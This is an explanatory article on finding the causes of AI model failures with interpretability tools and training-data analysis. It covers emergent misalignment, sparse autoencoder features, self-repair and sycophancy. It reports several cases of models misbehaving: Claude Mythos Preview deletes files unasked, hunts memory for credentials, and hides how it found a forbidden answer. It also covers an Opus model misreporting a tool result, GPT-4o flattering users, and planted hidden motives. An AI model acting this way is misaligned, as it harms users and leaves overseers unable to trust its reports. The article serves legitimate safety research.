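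The steering results show that the toxic persona feature can cause misaligned answers in GPT-4o and contributes to them in the fine-tuned versions, on the prompts tested, but not that it explains everything fine-tuning did. Steering with this feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. No single feature's effect matched the mix of bad behaviour in the fine-tuned models.

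In another result, which is only a correlation, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the study's misaligned models from its aligned ones. The feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas misaligned answers to the 44 prompts appeared only when the bad share reached about 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, even though that model scored 0% for misalignment on the same prompts. The feature can be a useful warning sign whether or not it causes misalignment, but a developer with a new model would also need to know how often it rises in harmless training runs.

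Together with OpenAI's results, two other studies provide fairly strong evidence that persona features are a cause of emergent misalignment in several models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. Steering aligned models with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction brought them back nearly to normal. A feature found in an already misaligned model may only reflect the misalignment rather than cause it, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning and compares interventions on them with interventions on random directions. However, all of these models learned their bad behaviour from data that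 researchers had chosen in order to produce it.

### 140 examples to reverse it

Reversing the behaviour took little data. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure answers, Wang and colleagues trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. That makes 140 examples, although the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, and the remaining case was ambiguous. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps lowered the rate to 0.5%.

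The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in a different field mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehaviour and does less to undo the original fine-tuning, which would be a form of masking. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original level under either repair, even after 180 steps.

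Neither repair used the toxic persona feature. The team could have retrained the model on good examples without examining its internals, just as Chen, Wen and Kirchner's research agents repaired most of their models without diagnosing them. Finding the feature did, however, offer an explanation of why narrow training had such broad effects, and a possible early warning.

The investigation was also easier than most. Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it easily and had a set of prompts that triggered it. They also compared a model before and after a short period of narrow training, with little else changed. They checked part of the method without the 44 prompts by ranking features on the fine-tuning data alone, although steering still required a known misbehaviour to measure. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were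 still in the top 100 of 2.1 million, which suggests that an investigator could have found them by reading the list.

### Two failures in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In the system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic lists attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features among the practical tools it used to investigate the model's behaviour. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English.

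Engineers had traced earlier cases of mixed languages to the serving software, but this time the cause seems to have been the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated with a tool that turns an activation into ordinary text. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The researchers trained both copies to make the reconstructions more accurate, and the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

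In one case, the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian before "vodka", the only word in the prompt that might have suggested it. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the reply was still in Russian. In all five cases they studied, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the reply began, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

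Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that this data caused the behaviour. The match between the prediction and the data is strong evidence, but it is a correlation. Retraining the model without those examples would test the claim directly. The swap from "vodka" to "champagne" was an intervention, and it ruled out one possible cause on one prompt. Even without proof, the diagnosis gave Anthropic something specific to remove.

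In the other failure, a user asked Opus 4.6 to calculate a sum by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. From outside, this could be an attempt to deceive the user or a failure to use the tool's result.

The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the wrong report, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the suggestion that the model had computed 491 first. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it contributed more to the reply than a feature for the tool's 92. The graph estimates the causes of only one reply.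 If the finding holds more widely, developers should train the model to report conflicts between its own calculations and a tool's output. Deliberate deception would need a different fix.

These descriptions can contain false claims. In one test, the description produced for a rhyming couplet wrongly listed "Wearing my white jacket" as a phrase in the text. Claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than claims about details, and true claims were more likely to recur across neighbouring tokens. False claims about the model's reasoning are harder to detect than invented quotations, which can be checked against the text. The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses and test them by other methods.

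They made one such test on an artificial failure. A system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number, so the prompt affected its answers. To test what the model had represented, the researchers edited the description of one activation so that even numbers earned a penalty, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. This suggests that the description identified a cause of the failure in that setting.

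The method still fails most of the time as a general tool for finding faults. Anthropic had automated investigators look for a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The investigators found it in 12% to 15% of attempts with these descriptions and in less than 3% without them.

### Destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

A later system card, for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a more serious failure. When early versions of this model worked as programming agents, they sometimes deleted files without being asked or overwrote a colleague's work. To study why, Anthropic took records of real sessions by its own staff, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from there many times. Engineers normally test for a decisive step by editing the model's instructions and replaying the session, but in these replays the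 researchers changed the model's activations.

Researchers steered the model with directions derived from stories about characters feeling particular emotions, and from text the model had written while playing particular personalities. Directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model less likely to reason before acting and more likely to do something destructive. Directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effects, as did those for personalities such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". In sessions without steering, activity before destructive actions was higher along the positive emotion directions and lower along the negative ones. The steering shows that these directions influenced the model's behavior in the sessions tested, and the unsteered sessions suggest that they also do so in normal use. Neither result shows that the model feels anything, because the emotion labels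 come from the stories.

In another session, the model lacked the credentials to sign its work and searched the computer's memory for them. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Suppressing this feature led the model to continue the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search, because the model then often refused to continue and described the task as unsafe. In some other sessions, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour and greater strengthening produced refusals.

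Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the action and its wrongness. An engineer who had tried only a strong increase would have concluded that the feature protects against the behaviour, and one who had tried only a decrease would have concluded that the feature causes the behaviour. A steering test should therefore include several strengths in both directions.

Features can also help show when in a run a failure occurred. In one task, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer. The model wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer, and submitted it without disclosing where it came from. It also widened its stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. No feature related to cheating was active when it wrote the search, but several became active once the answer had appeared. This suggests that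 the model found the answer by accident but deliberately concealed how it got it. The evidence is only correlational, and the inactive features are weaker evidence than the active ones because the sparse autoencoder may not contain the relevant feature.

Anthropic also used features to monitor the model's training, which changed some decisions about how to train it. It chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, sampled sessions from training, and flagged those in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% of a reference set. After automatic filtering, people reviewed the most worrying groups. In one flagged session, a bug in the training task had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. The result was technically correct, so training would have rewarded the workaround.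 Anthropic says it sometimes mitigated problems it found this way. For these decisions, the features only had to be good at finding suspicious sessions, even if they had no effect on the model's behaviour.

The same team had less success explaining why cheating on tasks and taking more action than the user wanted became more common during the later stages of training. The researchers could not trace these increases to particular features, partly because the effect of a feature on behaviour often changed as training went on. A plain text search of the training data for commands and phrases from the bad sessions sometimes turned up examples that had reinforced very similar behaviour.

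## Why the parts found inside a network may mislead

Steering a feature or removing an attention head shows what that part does only if it is a real unit of the network's computation and the rest of the network keeps working as before. Engineers can usually check both conditions in a serving pipeline, because people built the router and the cache as separate components. In a trained network, either condition can fail without the results showing it. Features may overlap, other parts may compensate for a missing one, a list of features may be incomplete, and incompatible explanations may pass the same tests.

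### Overlapping features

The first clear demonstration of superposition came from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then recover the original values:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned constants. When all five features were usually active, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero on most inputs, the network could store more than two by letting their directions overlap.

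To see what the overlap does to an experiment, take three features, A, B and C, and give each an arrow of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The network reads a feature by projecting its activity onto that feature's arrow. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so activity along one arrow also changes the readings of the others:

| Activity | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|
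| A at 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B at 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| None, but a researcher subtracts 1 along A | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When only A is active, the ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the overlap does no harm. When A and B are both active, each reads at half its true value. Pushing one feature down by 1 always raises the reading of each of the others by 0.5. If a researcher removes A to see what it does, the reading of B therefore doubles, and the change in the output mixes the loss of A with a gain in B. If nothing is active and the researcher subtracts A anyway, the network behaves as if B and C were half on.

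This can persist through training because the features rarely occur together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then B or C is active on only about 2% of the inputs where A is active. The case in the last row never occurs in training, because a feature in this example is either absent or present and can't be negative.

In a large network, the overlap between any two features can be much smaller. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so a push of 1 along one feature moves another by about 0.03, and a push of 10 moves it by about 0.3. Thousands of other features move too. Steering a model at many times a feature's normal strength, as Lindsey and colleagues often had to, therefore increases the risk of measuring side effects.

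Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is weak evidence of superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that features can be at right angles to one another and still not line up with the neurons. For example, if two features in two dimensions are both turned 45 degrees away from the neurons, each neuron responds to both features. Single neurons are then misleading, but changing the network's activity along one feature's direction does not affect the other feature.

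Researchers can deal with superposition by measuring how much features overlap and allowing for it. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) studies whether making features more nearly perpendicular isolates the effect of changing one. Researchers can also repeat a steering test with random directions of the same size, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, to check that the result depends on the chosen feature. The effect could still come from the feature's closest neighbours, so it helps to steer with those separately too.

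### Parts that compensate

Suppose one attention head adds 6 units to the logit of the answer "60" and a second head adds 1. If an engineer removes the first head and the second head's contribution rises to 5, the total falls only from 7 to 5. The ablation therefore measures the first head's contribution as 2 instead of 6. Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*. Anthropic's engineers found similar masking in their sampling code, but that masking came from a workaround that people had added.

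McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters partly made up for disruption to an earlier layer. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

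Some of this compensation happens without any other part changing its behaviour. A transformer rescales its activations before it computes the logits, and removing a head tends to shrink them, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. If the answer's logit is 10 and the rescaling raises it by 2%, the model regains 0.2 of the 0.5 that a removed head contributed. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed possibly 30% of self-repair to this step. They also found that repair varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss, and concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

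Two papers from 2026 disagree about what the compensating parts are doing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats them as dormant backups that become active when the main part fails. The paper studies GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the name. The margin between the two names was originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensated.

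Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such parts are active all along. On their account, each one responds in proportion to the signal from the main part, usually in the opposite direction, and removing the main part merely releases this opposition. A complete removal can't settle the matter, because both accounts predict the same result. Weakening the main part by half can, as the example with two heads shows:

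| Signal left in the first head | First head | Second head, if it is a dormant backup | Second head, if it responds in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The table assumes that the backup stays dormant until more than half the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they identified the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict, varied the signal in them in steps, and measured how 81 later parts responded. For 68 of the 81, the response followed a sloping straight line, and 52 of these 68 opposed the main signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of the range. On GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line.

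This is good evidence against a switch in most of the parts tested, but those parts were not a random sample, because Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsehood. The straight line also held only while the main signal stayed within its natural range. Gong and colleagues' method for finding compensating parts doesn't depend on who is right. It removes each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and ranks the candidates by how much their effect grows when the main heads are gone. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, this takes 284 evaluations of the network, while testing all pairs of heads would take more than 10,000. The method ranked a compensating head above a non-compensating one 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network.

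To find out what the first head contributed to "60", an engineer can hold the second head at its original value of 1 during the ablation, which gives the full loss of 6. An engineer who plans to repair the model by deleting the first head needs the smaller loss of 2, because the second head can respond in live use. Self-repair is a serious obstacle mainly for people who use only one of these tests to answer both questions.

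Ablation can also underrate a part even when no other part compensates for its removal. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that answer questions about pictures and sometimes contradict the picture by answering from general knowledge. In one of them, Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 attention heads together changed many answers, but in 85.5% of those cases, removing any one of the heads alone left the answer unchanged. Each head moved the model partway toward a different answer, and only the group moved it far enough to change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, a single head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

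Removing a component to test its importance can also overstate that importance. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) describes networks in which removing a component also cuts a path that other components share, so the measured loss includes the effect of cutting that path. In these networks, the loss from removing a component differed by roughly a factor of ten from the loss after retraining without it.

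### Incomplete lists of features

A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of only a few directions from a finite dictionary, so the sum rarely matches the activation exactly. The unexplained remainder appeared as error nodes in Lindsey and colleagues' graphs.

The remainder, which is the part of the activations the dictionary doesn't capture, can contain the fault even when it is small. Suppose the dictionary accounts for 90% of the variation in the shop model's activations, and the difference between a customer who writes "Hey" and one who writes "Hello" makes up only 2% of that variation. The dictionary could miss that difference completely. The engineers can check by patching only the remainder into the failing run. If the answer changes from 60 to 30, no feature in the dictionary would have explained the failure.

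The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might contain a single feature for return limits, while a larger one might have separate features for electronics, clothing and gifts. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. An engineer who suppresses the electronics feature and sees no change in answers about gifts might conclude that return limits don't matter for those answers. Suppressing the single feature in the smaller dictionary would have led to the opposite conclusion.

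Shi and colleagues report a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders but kept the directions close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a high score is poor evidence that training has found the directions the network uses. This result doesn't refute every finding made with a sparse autoencoder, because an experiment on a particular feature can include its own comparison with random directions.

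A simple encoder may also miss features that the network stores. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that can recover every combination of active features needs nearly as many dimensions as the square of the number of active features, up to a constant factor. A slower method, which searches for the sparsest combination that fits, needs a number of dimensions proportional to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. With ten features active at once, the linear map would need something like 100 dimensions and the slower method a few tens, ignoring constants.

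Several newer methods are meant to describe what the network computes as well as what it stores. Transcoders learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input, using sparse features in between. Parameter decomposition splits a large table of weights into simpler tables that add up to it, each ideally needed for only some inputs. A researcher can then remove one table and see which behaviour disappears. This is useful for finding faults because training changes the weights, and a repair has to change them too.

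Dividing up the weights does not get rid of superposition, however. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread points out that connections between features can be in superposition too. In the example with three arrows, the table of effective weights from each feature to each other feature is WᵀW:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

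The network's only task is to copy each feature, and the negative weights in this table are a by-product of fitting three arrows into a plane. Someone reading the table would wrongly conclude that each feature inhibits the other two.

Shi and colleagues recommend claiming only what the evidence supports, which means claiming that a feature explains behaviour only when an intervention shows it. The shop's engineers could act on a feature that passes this test even if the dictionary it came from is incomplete, as long as they don't take finding no other suspicious features as proof that none exist.

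### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even a complete list of a network's parts may not show what they compute. An explanation is *identifiable* if the evidence supports it over every incompatible alternative. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations were identifiable in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

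There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic. One is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". They use different intermediate steps, so one might expect a look inside the network to show which it follows. The trouble is that a neuron's activity is a number and someone has to decide what it stands for. Take a neuron that adds the two inputs:

| Inputs | Neuron's activity | Read with a cut-off of 0.5 | Read with a cut-off of 1.5 |
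|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower cut-off the neuron computes "A or B", and with the higher one it computes "A and B". An investigator can rule out either interpretation only if it doesn't fit the neurons that come before or after.

Starting from the network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits (subsets of neurons and connections) that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they looked for places in the network where changing an intermediate step had exactly the effect the algorithm required. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

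Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading, and choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left less of the network unused, but the reduction levelled off after four functions.

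These networks are tiny, and a language model has to do far more with each neuron. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models but argue that this needs to be demonstrated. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

The best reply comes from He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, who ask which claims about a mechanism a finite number of experiments can establish. Their answer depends on D, the average amount of information per experiment that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If D is zero, no amount of data will help. Otherwise, a test with a chance α of wrongly accepting the claim needs on average at least

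log(1/α) / D

experiments. With α at 5% and D at 0.1, the minimum is about 30. D shrinks with the square of the distance from the threshold in the claim, so a claim that is only half as far from being false costs about four times as much to establish.

He et al. tested claims such as "some set of at most three heads carries the answer" by activation patching, counting how often the model's answer changed to match another prompt's. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits. In 89% of cases, the effort required fell within the range they had registered beforehand.

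This result is compatible with the one from the XOR networks because its claims are narrower. Even if one set of three heads is enough, another set may be too, and what the heads compute remains an open question. An exhaustive search can sometimes also show that a set is unique. In five models built like GPT-2 small, exactly one pair of heads out of about 10,000 was enough for the name task at the chosen threshold. GPT-2 small was about as accurate but needed three heads, so a circuit found in one model may not exist in another that behaves the same way.

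### Good enough for a stated use

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer may not care which of 85 circuits is the true one if any of them lets her predict and control the network. One group of researchers made this argument in response to the charge that their interventions activated normally dormant pathways and so misrepresented the model. They said their explanation was still useful for prediction and control.

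The reply works when all the remaining explanations support the same action. Suppose the shop's engineers have two explanations for the wrong refund answers. In one, a casual tone weakens the effect of the policy page. In the other, the model falls back on a common limit whenever the customer doesn't give a purchase date. In the stored questions, every casual message lacks a date and every formal message has one, so both explanations fit. If the engineers rewrite each message formally and add the date before it reaches the model, the fix should work whichever explanation is right.

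Predicting a new failure is harder, because explanations that fit the old evidence may lead to different predictions about new cases, as with the two sepsis models that agreed on every past patient. If the shop introduces a form that attaches the purchase date to every message, the failure should disappear if the missing date caused it and continue if the tone did. An explanation that was good enough for the first repair is therefore not good enough to decide whether the form will help. The engineers can test the two explanations with a casual message that includes a date.

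CLIP, an image model that matches pictures with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this failure. A method that highlights the important part of the picture would have pointed to the label without explaining why it mattered. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and Kästner and Crook argue that this makes the failure easy to explain and predict.

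More than one explanation could lead to this prediction, because any account that includes those neurons gives researchers a reason to test written labels. The prediction also doesn't give the share of labels that would fool the model or show whether removing the neurons would be a good repair. In a stricter test, researchers would write down a forecast before anyone had seen the failure, and it would have to beat a forecast made from behaviour alone. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) sets up a test of this kind for steering. It examines whether researchers can forecast the side effects of changing a feature from properties measured beforehand, such as its overlap with other features and how often they are active together.

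### Do networks have functional parts?

These obstacles bear on a philosophical dispute about whether a trained network has parts the way a body has organs. Kästner and Crook think that sufficiently complex AI systems are best studied as if they were organisms, so researchers have to use the methods of the life sciences to discover the roles that training gives to components. Both accept that this takes more time and labour than applying a ready-made explanation tool, but think safety requires knowing how the whole system is organised.

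Rabiza, who likewise treats networks as mechanisms, concedes that single neurons are often inadequate units of analysis. His main example is a 2021 study of a curve-detecting circuit in an image model. The researchers aimed to work out the circuit's algorithm and then build it into a new network by hand. This is a demanding form of recomposition, because an engineer who has misunderstood a part will probably build one that doesn't work.

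Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also look for mechanisms but doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network. Neurons, weights and attention heads are easy to identify but often don't match any meaningful function. Williams and colleagues compare this with biology, where researchers may study organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the only real level. On this view, feature splitting is less alarming, because coarse and fine dictionaries may suit different purposes. Williams and colleagues use the same point to reject the complaint that looking inside a model is too reductionist for such a complex system.

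They also object to treating studies of behaviour and mechanisms as rivals. Behaviour shows what needs explaining, and patterns of errors can rule out mechanisms before anyone examines the inside of the network. The shop's engineers relied on this when they compared casual with formal questions.

A network in which no group of components had effects that carried over from one set of inputs to another would be evidence against Kästner and Crook, and against Rabiza. The name task shows how one might look for this. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main heads and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so nearly half the damage came from interactions. By Simon's standard, the single heads are like cubicles with thin partitions, but the group of eleven may still be like a room, connected much more weakly to everything else than its heads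 are to each other. If researchers had to keep enlarging such groups until they included most of the network, the analogy with organs would fail.

The behaviours studied so far have involved only a few parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found that removing one attention layer affected only a few later layers, and He and colleagues found that two or three heads could carry an answer. But the tasks in these studies have short, definite answers, which makes them easy to study and perhaps also easy to trace to a few parts. There is much less evidence about failures such as bad judgement over a long conversation.

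The claim that obvious units are usually the wrong ones would lose support if researchers kept finding single neurons or attention heads that do identifiable jobs. Ahmad and colleagues' results count somewhat against it, since one or two neurons carried more than half of the true-or-false verdict in each of their four models. But Williams and colleagues say only that such units often fail, so a few successes don't refute them. Finding one way to divide a network that was best for prediction, control and repair would be stronger evidence against their view that the right division depends on the purpose.

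Their view is harder to test than the others, because a researcher whose decomposition fails at one purpose can always say that it suits another. Researchers can prevent this by stating the purpose and the test in advance, as He and colleagues did when they registered their claims and the expected drawbacks. An investigator's purpose is usually clear. Someone must be able to change the parts, and changing them must remove the failure on inputs other than those used to find it.

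## Tracing the fault back to training

Suppose the shop's engineers find the features that lead the model to promise refunds the shop doesn't owe. Training strengthened these features because the reward signal came from star ratings, and customers gave higher ratings to replies that made promises, so nothing in the network has broken. An engineer could weaken the features, but another training run on the same ratings would probably bring them back. The engineers therefore need to explain how training produced them.

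In one respect, training is easier to study than the trained network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in the training process is hidden. A developer knows the network's architecture, the data, the objective and the rule that updates the weights, and can record every intermediate value. But these parts interact over a very large number of small updates, so a developer can know each one exactly and still be unable to predict what the trained network will do.

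### The stages of training

In *pre-training*, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. A number called the loss measures how badly it predicts, and each update moves the weights θ a small distance η in the direction that lowers the loss L fastest:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

The shop's model probably learned to expect 60 days at this stage.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next two stages of the company's training process. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model trains on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, and each update favours the ones that score well on several reward signals. The resulting behaviour depends on which signals the developer includes and how heavily it weights each one.

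Fine-tuning on responses from existing models means that one model's habits can enter the training data of the next. This matters for repairs, because the process that creates a fault may differ from the process that keeps it going. Say the shop trains each new chatbot on the previous one's chats. At first 1% of chats contain an unjustified promise, but because of the star ratings, a chat with a promise is twice as likely as any other to get into the training data. If the new model copies the frequencies in its data, the odds of a promise follow a simple rule:

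odds in the next model = s × odds in this model

Here s is how much likelier a chat with a promise is to get in, so s = 2 to begin with.

| Model | How the shop picks the training chats | Chats with an unjustified promise |
|---|---|---|
| First | – | 1.0% |
| Second | By star rating (s = 2) | 2.0% |
| Third | By star rating (s = 2) | 3.9% |
| Fourth | By star rating (s = 2) | 7.5% |
| Fifth, if the shop ignores ratings | At random (s = 1) | 7.5% |
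| Fifth, if the shop also deletes nine in ten promises | At random, then a filter (s = 0.1) | 0.8% |

The ratings created the habit, but copying is enough to maintain it, so an engineer who removed the ratings and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that they had never been the cause.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company traced a fault of this kind, its models' habit of mentioning goblins. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but use of the words rose even more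 with GPT-5.4.

This time OpenAI found that the mentions were very unevenly distributed. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of them, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the responses' goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses produced the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of the two rates was

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. OpenAI took this as evidence that a general trend in internet language was not the cause, because such a trend would have spread the mentions more evenly.

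The breakdown doesn't separate the effect of the personality's prompt from the effect of its training, though. The prompt told the model to be playful and to treat the world as strange, which may well produce some goblins by itself. So OpenAI examined the reinforcement learning, using Codex to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

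Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. It doesn't show whether the signal rewarded the words themselves or a playfulness that came with them. This makes little difference to training, since reinforcement learning raises the probability of the whole response, including the goblins. The 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

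OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared in responses without it. To see whether the habit was spreading, the team tracked how often goblins were mentioned during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To use invented numbers, if mentions tripled from 2% to 6% with the prompt, they might have gone from 0.03% to 0.09% without it. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so an update that makes goblins more likely in one can easily make them more likely in the other. Emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in one field affects answers in others, is a much more serious case of a behaviour spreading beyond its training conditions.

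OpenAI says only that the evidence, taken together, suggests this kind of transfer. Some other part of training could have raised both rates. A training run without the Nerdy reward would test the transfer explanation directly, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

### Why GPT-5.5 had goblins too

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, but it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison.

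OpenAI explains the fault as a loop like the one in the shop's chats. Playful responses receive a higher reward, and some of them mention goblins, so goblins become more common in the responses the model writes during training. Developers then reuse some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to mention goblins. When the company searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

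GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company couldn't keep these examples out. The data shows that the habit could have spread through them, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of the increase came from reused responses, or whether GPT-5.5 also trained with the Nerdy reward. If it did, the reward was still creating the habit while the reused responses maintained it.

In March, the personality would have passed a but-for test as the cause, since mentions fell as soon as it was retired. But retiring it removed only the setting where the habit showed most strongly. The habit remained in the weights and in the training data for the next model.

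### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI could point to one reward signal in the goblin case, but by its account, no single change was obviously at fault in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. That update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them in one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users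 sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user describes a bad business plan, and the model writes an honest reply and a flattering one. The primary signal scores them 0.8 and 0.5. Two new signals, which both depend on what users like, each score them 0.4 and 0.9. Each new signal takes 20% of the total weight away from the primary one:

| Signals in use | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
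|---|---|---|
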